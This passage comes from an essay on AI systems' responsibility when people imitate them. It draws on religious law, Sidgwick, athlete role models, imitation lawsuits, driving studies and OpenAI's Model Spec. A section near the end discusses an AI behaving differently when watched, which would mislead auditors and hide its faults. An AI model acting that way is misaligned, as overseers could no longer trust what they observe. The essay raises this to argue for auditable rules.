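Paul also limits the duty. In the tenth chapter he tells the Corinthians to eat whatever the market sells without asking where it came from, and to accept what a host serves. If someone at the table points out that the meat comes from a sacrifice, they should abstain for that person's sake. So the duty arises when a particular person may be misled, and doesn't require believers to give up meat in general. The temple dinner is a less certain example, because Paul also warns against taking part in the worship of demons,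 and some readers conclude that he thought such dinners were wrong no matter who was watching.

Two things change when we apply this to AI. First, a developer with millions of users can be nearly certain that some of them will be misled, without knowing which, so a duty that Paul could confine to certain meals might apply all the time. Second, Paul was offering to restrict his own diet, but when a developer restrains an AI, passengers, patients and users bear much of the loss. Giving up one's own liberty is admirable, but a developer needs a further argument to give up benefits on other people's behalf.

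The gap Paul described between the two believers was also one of knowledge, which teaching can close. The former idol-worshipper might in time come to share the confident believer's view, whereas teaching won't give a driver faster reactions.

### Appearances and prominent people in rabbinic law

Jewish law has a category of rules, known as *marit ayin* ("appearance to the eye"), about permitted acts that look forbidden. Commentators give two reasons for these rules. The first is that onlookers may wrongly suspect the person of breaking the law. The second, which concerns imitation, is that onlookers may conclude that the forbidden act is allowed and do it themselves.

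An early example is in the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE. A traveller whose clothes get soaked on the Sabbath may spread them in the sun when he reaches a town, but not where people can see, because they might think he washed them that day. The rabbis disagreed about how far to take such rules. Rav, a leading teacher of the third century, held that anything the sages had banned for the sake of appearances was forbidden even in the innermost room. That seems excessive for a man drying a coat, but it makes more sense for anyone who can't be sure no one is watching, which includes most developers.

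Later authorities found a less burdensome solution. Jewish law forbids cooking or eating meat with milk, but almond milk is not dairy. Moses Isserles, writing in sixteenth-century Poland, advised people who served meat in almond milk to leave some almonds beside it, so that anyone watching would see why the dish was allowed. Many modern authorities don't require such a sign once a substitute is so common that nobody would mistake it for milk.

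The almonds work because they show the feature that makes the act permissible. The words "self-driving" on the side of a car are less useful, since other drivers learn from them that a computer is in charge but not what allows it to follow closely. A coding agent could do the equivalent of the almonds by listing the tests it ran next to the change it merged.

Prominent people face stricter standards. The Talmud, the later compilation that discusses the Mishnah, mentions a mansion that non-Jewish contractors built outside the Sabbath boundary for a scholar named Mar Zutra. The ordinary rule allowed this, but two of his colleagues refused to enter the house, and by one account he refused too. The Talmud explains that an important person is different.

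Rav applied a similar standard to himself. Asked what would count as bringing God's name into disrepute, he gave the example of taking meat from a butcher without paying at once. The medieval commentator Rashi explains that the butcher might take Rav for a thief and learn from him to treat theft lightly. Rav was going to pay, so the delay was harmless in itself, but the butcher could see only the delay, much as a student may see only an AI's short answer. Another rabbi, Abaye, added that the concern doesn't arise where butchers normally go round to collect their money, because everyone there understands why a customer hasn't paid yet.

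### Sidgwick on the exceptional agent

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874; Book IV, chapter 5), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked whether someone with unusual abilities may break a rule that most people ought to keep. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by their effects on everyone's happiness. He thought an act could be right when a few people do it and harmful when many do. His example was celibacy. If everyone chose it, humanity would die out, but a person may still choose it because there is no real danger that everyone will.

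So the case for an exception can depend on its staying rare, and the agent has to consider whether their example will spread. Sidgwick doubted that a conscientious person could often be confident that breaking a generally useful rule would do no harm. He also concluded, admitting the paradox, that if an act is beneficial in itself and harmful only as an example, it may be right to do it in secret and wrong to do it openly. He added that this doctrine should stay fairly secret too, because people who heard it would be too quick to think themselves exceptional.

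Bernard Williams later called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. He thought it suited an elite who keep their real reasons from the people they govern. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that secrecy can make an act right, though openness is usually the better policy.

It is safer for an AI system to show people both what it did and the tests and reasoning that made it safe. If a coding agent hides the tests and reasoning behind a risky edit, people can copy the edit without knowing about them. Hiding the edit too could prevent the copying, but it would make the agent harder to oversee.

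Sidgwick's condition that the exception stay rare is also harder for an AI to meet. A gifted person who breaks a rule is one case among millions, but when a developer allows a model to break it, every copy of the model does so from the first day.

### Athletes as role models

In a 1993 television advertisement for Nike, the basketball player Charles Barkley said that he was not a role model. He said he was paid to play basketball, and that raising children was their parents' job. Karl Malone, another leading player, replied in *Sports Illustrated* that other people choose athletes as role models, and athletes can decide only whether to be good ones.

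The philosopher Christopher Wellman turned this dispute into an imagined dialogue between the two men, *Do Celebrated Athletes Have Special Responsibilities to Be Good Role Models?* (2003). He argues that influence gives athletes an extra reason to behave well, whether or not they asked to be role models. If thousands of teenagers will drive the way a basketball star drives, the star has thousands more reasons than the rest of us to drive carefully.

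Earl Spurgin, in *Hey, How Did I Become a Role Model?* (2012), is concerned with how far such duties extend, especially where privacy is at stake. Fans follow athletes' marriages and holidays as well as their games. If admiration alone created a duty, strangers could impose standards on an athlete's whole life by paying attention to it. Someone who accepts a job that involves setting an example, such as teaching, is in a different position from someone who is merely famous.

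Barkley also argues that skill at basketball is no evidence of wisdom about anything else, so fans who copy an athlete's private life are making a poor inference. People who copy an AI's way of working are making a better inference, because they copy it in the activity it excels at. Their mistake is therefore more understandable, and harder to correct by telling them to be more sensible.

### Copied stunts in court

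American courts have considered whether broadcasters must pay when a viewer copies something dangerous. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island decided one such case, *DeFilippo v. National Broadcasting Co., Inc.*, in 1982. Johnny Carson, the host of *The Tonight Show*, had taken part in a mock hanging on the show with the stuntman Dar Robinson and was unharmed. Thirteen-year-old Nicky DeFilippo died several hours after the broadcast. His parents alleged that he had been imitating the stunt and sued for negligence, among other claims.

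No Rhode Island court had ruled on the question before. Justice Murray, writing for the court, held that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the parents' claim because the programme had not incited anyone to copy the stunt. Robinson had warned viewers not to try it. As far as the court knew, Nicky was the only viewer who had copied it, and the judges feared that broadcasters would censor themselves if they had to pay for one child's reaction.

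A year earlier, the Supreme Court of Georgia had decided *Walt Disney Productions v. Shannon*. A children's programme had shown viewers how to make a sound effect by spinning a small pellet inside a balloon. An eleven-year-old boy tried it with a larger piece of lead, the balloon burst, and the lead partially blinded him in one eye. The programme had invited children to try the trick, so his claim looks stronger than the DeFilippos', but he lost too. About 16 million children had watched, and he was the only one known to have been injured.

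The result was different in *Weirum v. RKO General*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1975. A radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, who had not been listening to the contest. The court upheld a verdict against the station. The teenagers hurried because of the station's offer, not because they were imitating anyone.

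These decisions protect AI developers less than they protected the broadcasters, because they rest largely on freedom of speech and a platoon's following distance isn't speech. Chatbots are a less clear case. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The moral question is also separate from the legal one. A court may refuse to make a broadcaster pay damages because of the effect on broadcasting in general, without thinking that the broadcaster behaved well.

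### Where the comparisons break down

The most obvious difference is the number of observers. One injury among 16 million viewers looks like a freak accident. If an AI model set an equally risky example for 100 million users, and each saw it once, we would expect about six injuries. But a model may repeat its example in every conversation, whereas a television stunt is over in minutes. If each user saw the example every day, with the same risk each time, we would expect about 2,300 injuries a year.

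A developer also makes one decision for every copy of a model. Each athlete has to control their own temper every day for years, and most of us sympathise when one of them fails. A developer has time to consult other people before deciding, and can reverse the decision later. This strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible. But because the decision applies to every copy, an unnecessary restriction will affect everyone who uses the model.

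Spurgin's concern about privacy mostly disappears for an automated car, which has no private life for the public to examine. Its driving is the product the company chose to put on the road. The company can't say, as Barkley could, that strangers made it prominent against its wishes, because it wanted as many customers as possible. However, people beside the road who never bought anything from the company also see its cars.

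Children also see how AI systems behave, and the small experiment with robots suggests that they are easier to influence than adults. The argument from adult responsibility doesn't apply to them. A parent who doesn't know what makes an AI's behaviour safe can't explain it to a child, so parental supervision, which Barkley recommended, isn't always enough.

Wellman's argument for special duties depends on influence, which doesn't require admiration. It can therefore apply to AI systems even though people may not want to be like them in the way teenagers want to be like a basketball star. The people who began to say "delve," for example, were probably not trying to resemble a chatbot. A lack of admiration matters to the argument only if it reduces how much people copy AI, which evidence can settle case by case.

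These differences shift the burden towards the developer when people copy without noticing, can't find out what they lack, or put someone else at risk. An adult who knows about the gap and risks only their own time or money has a much weaker claim on the developer. Most real cases are mixed. The programmer who merges a large untested change could have asked the agent about its tests, but the customers who lose their data had no way to ask.

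### Acting and advising

An AI that gives advice has a duty to consider whether the listener can follow it safely, which an AI doing its own work does not have. This duty exists because advice is meant to be followed, and it doesn't depend on a theory of imitation. A mountaineer who sends a beginner up a route that only an expert can climb has given bad advice, even if the mountaineer climbs it every week. The correct advice is therefore the version that the listener can carry out safely.

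The complaint that capable people lose out to protect others is also much weaker when it concerns advice than when it concerns action, because an adviser can ask what the listener knows and answer a beginner differently from an expert. A platoon can't adjust its gap according to which drivers might copy it.

The line between acting and teaching isn't always clear. When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent is acting, and the user may never intend to do the job themselves. If the user adds "show me how, so I can do it next time", the agent is also teaching, and a method that depends on the agent's speed is a bad lesson.

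A user may also ask the AI what it would do. "I would skip that test" could be true and still be bad advice. The AI needs to add that it can rerun everything in seconds and that the user should write the test first. When people recommend one thing and do another, we suspect them of hypocrisy and tend to follow what they do. An AI can have a good reason for the difference, but it has to explain that reason to the user.

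Advice can also reach people it wasn't meant for, like the father of the woman with chest pain. He never asked the AI anything, so it had no chance to adjust its answer to him. To him, his daughter's advice is only an example. The AI could have reduced the risk by giving its reasons along with its conclusion, so that she remembered "wait, because you are 30 and it hurts when you press on it" rather than "chest pain can wait".

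### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, follows this division. The October 2025 version has detailed rules for advice but never mentions that people might imitate the assistant. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention imitation either.

On risky advice, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider how dangerous the activity is and how much knowledge or skill the user would need to do it safely. In one example, a user on a video call points to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The assistant should assume the user is a beginner and recommend professional guidance. It should not answer "Just pick it up and start cutting!", although that answer might be acceptable for a lumberjack.

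OpenAI's rules for action are mainly about side effects. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup, doing a trial run and recording what it did. These are good habits for people too, so anyone who copied them would be safer. But OpenAI also prefers actions that the assistant can easily reverse to those that the user would have to reverse. This makes sense for the task in hand, but it doesn't account for what would happen to someone who copied the assistant's action and couldn't reverse it.

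OpenAI considers in two places how a model's behaviour might change people or society. It warns against asking users to confirm every trivial step, because they could get used to approving everything automatically. It also tells the assistant not to avoid topics in a way that would shut some viewpoints out of public life "if repeated at scale". A rule about imitation would need to account for both the habits an assistant might create and the combined effect of one policy across many conversations.

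The *Model Spec* also affects what people see of the assistant's reasoning. OpenAI generally prefers a direct answer, followed by any explanation. If a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, the assistant should give its estimate first, but it must also give the assumptions behind it, which let the reader check the method. OpenAI may hide the model's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the reasoning may contain content that OpenAI's policies don't allow.

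OpenAI's general principles favour leaving responsibility with adults. OpenAI wants to avoid paternalism and writes that the assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". If a user asks how to prevent shoplifting and then uses the answer to steal, OpenAI treats this as human misuse rather than a fault in the AI. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to imitation, because a person who copies an AI in good faith isn't misusing it.

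A model that follows these rules should not decide for itself to set a good example to the public. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be deciding what is good for society on a very broad range of questions. So if OpenAI wanted its agents to work in smaller steps for the sake of people who might copy them, it would have to make that a written rule that others could object to, which is close to the opposite of Sidgwick's secrecy.

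OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts the safety of users aged 13 to 17 ahead of other goals when they conflict, and asks for extra care with dangerous activities. ChatGPT will also treat users as under 18 if the company can't be confident of their age, though adults can prove that they are older. This is the same principle as designing for a person of ordinary ability when you don't know who is watching, except that a misjudged adult can correct the mistake.

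Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also ask the assistant to behave in ways that are safe for people to copy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a maths tutoring service tells the assistant to give hints instead of solutions, and the assistant does so even when the student demands the answer. People who only see the results of an AI's work can't instruct it. OpenAI asks the assistant to avoid disrupting them, but it usually won't know they are there.

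## Choosing a response and counting its cost

For a developer who accepts some responsibility for copying, the least burdensome response is to leave the AI's behaviour as it is. The other responses, in rough order of increasing burden, are to explain why the AI can do something that people shouldn't, to warn people, to keep the behaviour out of sight, to use the human-safe version for some audiences, and to use it always. The order varies from case to case. For example, hiding a car's behaviour behind a motorway barrier costs far more than changing the car's software.

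### Leaving the behaviour alone

Doing nothing is reasonable if few people see the behaviour or few of them copy it. Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, found a case like this in a simulator, where 51 people drove on a three-lane motorway three times. On the first drive, all the other vehicles were human-driven. On the other two, 43% of them were automated and travelled in platoons of two or three with gaps of 0.3 seconds. In one of these drives the platoons could use any lane, and in the other they kept to a dedicated lane.

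When the platoons could use any lane, people followed the car ahead no more closely than they did in all-human traffic, and they accepted similar gaps when joining or leaving the motorway. The platoons were short and scattered, so nobody spent long beside one.

The SWOV experiment suggests that this may change as automated cars become more common. A developer who leaves the AI's behaviour unchanged should therefore watch for people's habits moving towards the AI's as they see more of it. *Driver behavioural adaptations*, also from SWOV, recommends building social contagion into the traffic simulations that planners use. A simulation in which people always drive as they do now can't predict such a shift.

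### Explaining why the AI can do it

A coding agent can explain itself in two sentences: "I merged this without a review because 400 tests cover it. If your project has fewer, write the tests first." This takes almost no effort, and the agent can keep working as before. A platoon of automated vehicles can't explain itself this way, but a driving course could explain its behavior in advance.

There is little evidence on whether such explanations work. Razmi Rad and colleagues report that more educated drivers did not shorten their following distance when driving next to the platoons' lane, perhaps because they knew more about automated vehicles, as some were students in the researchers' department. But the study's statistical models show only that more educated drivers kept a longer following distance in general, not that the lane affected them less. The researchers call for a test of whether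 people still copy automated vehicles after learning how their own abilities differ from the vehicles'.

Explanations are also hardest to give when the teacher and learner have different information. *Show or Tell?* reports a teaching game in which teachers and learners did not always see the same things. This mismatch harmed verbal teaching more than demonstration, though demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. An agent that says "the tests passed" doesn't help a beginner who can't see which tests it ran or what they cover, so the agent has to describe them.

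An explanation has failed if people can repeat it but don't change how they act. This could easily happen with driving, since most of Louw and colleagues' participants thought the automated car left an unsafe gap to the car ahead, yet they still followed more closely afterwards.

### Warning people

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning stops people from adopting an AI's mistakes. They reused the invented diagnosis from their 2023 study, with an AI that was again wrong about every sample of one kind.

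The first experiment, with 175 students, compared three introductions to the AI. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI got wrong.

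| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

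After the AI was turned off, people who had read a warning about its errors made 38% to 63% fewer of those errors than people who had not. The third experiment gives the best estimate of how much of the AI's influence remained, because it included a group that worked without the AI. Compared with that group, the error rate was 18 percentage points higher among unwarned people and 9 points higher among warned people, so about half of the influence remained despite the warning.

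The true effect could be smaller or larger. In the first experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. In the third, the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant either. The 9-point gap between the warned group and the people who never had the AI is too large to treat as no effect, although Vicente and Matute emphasise that it was not significant.

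The warnings also made no detectable difference to how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, both groups that had used the AI leaned towards its bias on these samples more than the group that had not used it. A warning may therefore help people avoid a mistake they have already seen without helping them much in new situations.

The warning may have worked by prompting people to check the AI's advice from the start. It probably did not work by telling them how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy made the most mistakes, even though their estimate of its error rate, 22%, was the closest of the three groups to the true 17%.

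These warnings were about an AI's mistakes, but a platoon's short gap is not a mistake. A warning for drivers would have to say that the gap is safe for the platoon but unsafe for a human driver, and Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning.

Warnings can also put people off a system that deserves their trust. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people trusted a fair model less after an explicit warning about bias. A developer should therefore check whether people make the AI's errors when they work alone, and whether they reject advice or habits that would have helped them.

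### Keeping the behaviour out of sight

In Razmi Rad and colleagues' experiment, people followed other vehicles more closely when platoons had their own lane than when platoons could use any lane. A separate lane might reduce imitation if it kept platoons out of sight, but this one had only road signs and a painted buffer, with no barrier. People driving near it kept headways 0.128 seconds shorter than in human traffic, or about 3.6 metres at 100 km/h. When they were following another vehicle, they were within 1.5 seconds of it 43% of the time, compared with 36% in human traffic and 33% when the platoons could use any lane. They also joined the motorway through gaps 0.58 seconds shorter than in human traffic.

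Everyone drove in human traffic first, so practice may account for part of these differences. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two drives with platoons, because their order was random. The researchers suggest that putting all the platoons in one lane made them more noticeable and kept people beside them for longer. Participants also knew what the lane was for, but they could not tell which vehicles were automated when the platoons used every lane.

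A solid barrier works better than a marked buffer. In *Car-following behavioural adaptation when driving next to automated vehicles*, Schoenmakers, Yang and Farah (2021) found that 34 drivers aged 20 to 30 followed the car ahead more closely when the automated vehicles' lane was open or marked with a buffer than when it was behind a guardrail. Razmi Rad and colleagues attribute this to the barrier partly blocking the drivers' view of the platoons. They add that barriers are expensive, make a road less flexible, and were associated in earlier research with more crashes near where the barrier begins. Reserving a lane for automated vehicles also slows other drivers unless a large share of traffic, perhaps 30% to 50%, is automated.

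Separation doesn't protect the people inside the lane either. *The impact of the presence and utilization policy* (2024) found that drivers in a dedicated lane followed more closely and merged into smaller gaps. This could let the lane carry more traffic but also raises the risk of collisions.

A software company can easily hide an AI's behaviour from users, for example by showing them a finished change without the steps that led to it. But it should still show the tests, and keep a full record of any hidden steps for the people who oversee the system. If people copy the result anyway and guess wrongly how the AI got there, that is a sign that hiding has failed.

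### Acting so that people understand

The remaining responses change what the AI does. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studied how people change their behaviour when someone is learning from them. A cook who is alone prepares a chicken as efficiently as is safe. In front of a beginner, the same cook might wash their hands where the beginner can see, to show that raw meat must not touch other food.

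Their model of this has three steps. It starts with the chance that someone who is just doing a task would take a certain path to a certain goal. It then works out what an observer who saw that path would infer about the goal. Finally, a demonstrator who wants to be understood prefers paths that lead the observer to the right goal:

P_show(path | goal) ∝ P_observer(goal | path)^α.

The higher α is, the more strongly the demonstrator favours the clearest path.

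Suppose people going to a building's library take the stairs half the time and the corridor half the time, while people going to its café always take the corridor. An observer who thinks both destinations equally likely will be sure that someone on the stairs is going to the library, but will see only a one in three chance (0.5 / 1.5) that someone in the corridor is. Someone showing the way to the library would therefore take the stairs 75% of the time if α is 1 and 90% if α is 2, compared with 50% for someone just going there.

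Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. The people showing a partner the task took the more informative route in 1.82 of every 3 relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing it.

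In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The people who were showing walked over more kinds of safe tile and sometimes went back and forth across them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard learning program estimated the tiles' values more accurately from the paths of the people who were showing.

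Showing did not lower scores in this experiment because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points. Similarly, if a coding agent can test a change just before or just after merging it with equal risk, it may as well test first to show a watching programmer that the test matters. But a platoon of vehicles that widens its gaps to set an example takes up more road space.

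The experiment also had no ability gap, because anyone who learned which tiles were safe could walk on them. But showing people more clearly how a platoon drives would not make it safe for them to drive that way, so the AI has to show them a version that is safe for humans.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the problem of unequal ability. It pairs strong chess engines with much weaker partners in two team games. In one, a coin toss before each move decides whether the engine or its partner plays, and they can't consult. In the other, one teammate chooses which kind of piece to move and the other chooses the move. The partner may then ruin a brilliant plan that the engine has set up, much like the player who copies AlphaZero's queen move without knowing what comes next.

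The weak partners were versions of Maia, a program that imitates the moves of ordinary human players. Hamade and colleagues built three engines that accounted for the partner's weakness. One searched ahead while predicting the partner's likely replies, another learned by playing the team game, and the third estimated the likely outcome of the next few moves with that partner.

In the team games, these engines did better than a conventional engine modelled on AlphaZero, though they were weaker at ordinary chess. Being a good teammate is therefore a different skill from being good at chess, and an engine can gain one by giving up some of the other.

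The opposing team also had a weak player, and some of the new engines' gain came from luring that player into mistakes. An AI that learns what people find difficult can use this against them as well as to help them, so a developer needs to check which it is doing.

The engines also failed with a weak partner whose style differed from the one they were built for, and the study had no human partners. The partners took over from the engine mid-game and did not learn from it, so the study is evidence about fitting an AI to weaker players, not about imitation.

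### Choosing the audience

An AI that uses the human-safe version only for some people needs to know who is watching and what they can do. A tutoring service can ask its students, and a coding agent can use small, tested steps on accounts from a beginners' course. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a single model of how people play chess at many skill levels. A model like this could help a chess tutor predict which moves a given student can follow up. There is no comparable model of what a driver in the next lane can do, but a car could keep longer gaps in busy traffic and shorter ones on an empty road.

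This response fails if people learn the risky version from someone else's session, as when a beginner watches a recording of an expert working with the same agent. It also fails if the AI often mistakes experts for beginners and slows them down needlessly.

### Changing the behaviour for everyone

Always using the human-safe version is the simplest policy to state and check, and it suits an AI that can't tell who is watching. It is also a good choice when that version has only a tiny disadvantage, as with the order of testing and merging. Louw and colleagues' advice that automated cars should keep longer headways is one such policy.

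The burden of the policy falls on everyone who uses the system, including those with nobody around to copy them. The policy has failed if other people's habits stay the same. It can also fail if users move to a competitor whose product still takes the risk, because the careful company loses customers and the public sees as much risky behaviour as before. In that case, a standard shared by companies may achieve more than restraint by a single company.

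### Behaving differently when watched

An AI that changes its behaviour for an audience may be harder to trust. Overseers learn about a system by watching it, which only works if it behaves the same way when they are absent. If a coding agent works in small, tested steps when a person is watching and in large ones otherwise, an auditor who watches it will be misled about how it does most of its work. Training a system to notice observers could also make it better at hiding faults from them.

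The usual reply is that the developer can publish the policy. If everyone knows that the agent works in small steps on beginners' accounts, it deceives nobody by doing so. The cook who washes their hands conspicuously in front of a student isn't deceiving anyone either. In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a demonstration depends on both sides understanding that the actor means to convey something. A published policy should therefore also help people learn from what they see.

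I think the reply succeeds, but only if the rule depends on something an auditor can set and check, such as the type of account or road. A rule such as "Be careful when people are watching" requires the system to infer whether it has an audience, and nobody outside can verify that inference. An auditor should be able to switch the account type, compare how the system behaves with each, and read the records of both. The AI's behaviour should also never depend on whether an evaluator is present. A developer who can't meet these conditions would do better to use one version for everyone.

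### The break-even test

To decide whether a change is worth its cost, a developer can compare the harm it would prevent with the benefit it would give up. Let *c* be the benefit given up each time the AI acts, *N* the number of observers, *q* the added chance that each of them copies the act, and *h* the harm per copy. The change is worth making if

*N* × *q* × *h* > *c*,

which means that copying has to be more common than

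*q* = *c* / (*N* × *h*).

The word "added" excludes people who would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a driver who always tailgates doesn't count, since a longer gap in the platoon would not have stopped them.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a longer gap costs a platoon 2 cents per kilometre in fuel and road space, and 20 drivers see each kilometre of its driving. Suppose also that each kilometre driven with a copied short gap does 5 cents of harm on average, equivalent to one extra $50,000 crash per million kilometres. The break-even copying rate is 2 / (20 × 5) = 2%, so the longer gap is worth its cost if more than one driver in fifty would copy the short one because of the platoon.

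The answer is sensitive to every input.

| Change to the example | Break-even copying rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 200 observers | 0.2% |
| 2 observers | 20% |
| Longer gap costs 0.5 cents | 0.5% |
| Each driver who copies keeps it up for 10 km | 0.2% |
| Copying does 1 cent of harm per km | 10% |

With one observer and 1 cent of harm, the break-even rate would be 200%, so no amount of copying could justify the change. The harm per copy can also fall over time. Razmi Rad and colleagues point out that collision avoidance could keep human-driven cars from following too closely, although replacing all the cars on the road would take time and money.

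People may also copy the human-safe version, which is a benefit of changing to it. If an extra 1% of observers keep a longer gap because of the change, and this is worth 3 cents per kilometre, the gain is 20 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.6 cents. The break-even rate for copying the short gap then falls to (2 − 0.6) / 100 = 1.4%. If the change instead removed a good habit that people had been copying from the platoon, such as steady speed, at a loss of 0.6 cents, the break-even rate would rise to 2.6%.

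This test only compares a change with doing nothing, so a change that passes may not be the best response. Suppose 3% of observers copy the short gap, which does 3 cents of harm per kilometre. The table compares four responses, again with invented figures.

| Response | Cost per km | Copying prevented | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the short gap | 0 | 0% | 3.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
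| Warn drivers | 0.1 cents | 20% | 2.4 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Long gap in busy traffic only | 0.8 cents | 80% | 0.6 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Long gap everywhere | 2.0 cents | 100% | 0 | 2.0 cents |

Keeping the long gap everywhere is better than doing nothing, but it costs 1.2 cents more than keeping it only in busy traffic and prevents just 0.6 cents more harm.

The totals also count a cent lost by a passenger the same as a cent of harm to a stranger. Someone who thinks harm to people who never chose the risk should count double can set *h* at 10 cents, which halves the original break-even rate to 1%. The calculation can't determine whether a restriction is paternalistic, because that also depends on who bears the risk.

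### What to measure after release

The copying rate is usually the least certain input, and it can be worth paying to measure it. Suppose the developer in the example thinks it equally likely that 5% of observers copy the platoon or that none do. Making the change saves 3 cents per kilometre if people copy and costs 2 cents if they don't, so it saves 0.5 cents on average. A developer who knew the answer would make the change only if people copied, and would save 1.5 cents on average. A trial that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 1 cent for every kilometre driven afterwards.

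The trial should measure what people do, because they may not notice that their behavior has changed. The drivers in Louw and colleagues' study seemed unaware that they were driving differently. For platoons, roadside sensors could record how many nearby drivers follow the vehicle ahead by less than a second, both beside a platoon and farther along the road after it has gone. For coding agents, the trial could record how often people test and split up changes they write without the agent. Measurements should begin before release and continue in places that haven't yet received the system or the change.

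Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. If 10% of drivers normally follow at less than a second, a study would need about 3,800 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if drivers on the same road tend to behave alike. No simulator study is close to that size, but sensors on a busy motorway could count that many cars in a few hours.

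A developer should also track the benefit lost and any harm caused by the change. In Saljoqi and colleagues' experiment, people drove closer to the car ahead when they were among cautious cars, so making cars keep a longer gap could lead people to leave a shorter one.

A developer should decide in advance which results would reverse its choice, because once it has paid for one policy it will be tempted to explain away bad news. With a break-even rate of 2%, a developer that kept the short gap should lengthen it if the whole 95% confidence interval for the added copying rate is above 2%. A developer that lengthened the gap should restore the short one if the whole interval is below 2%, or if drivers beside the longer gap turn out to follow more closely than before. If the interval includes 2%, the trial should continue, unless the interval is so narrow that the two choices are about equally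 good.
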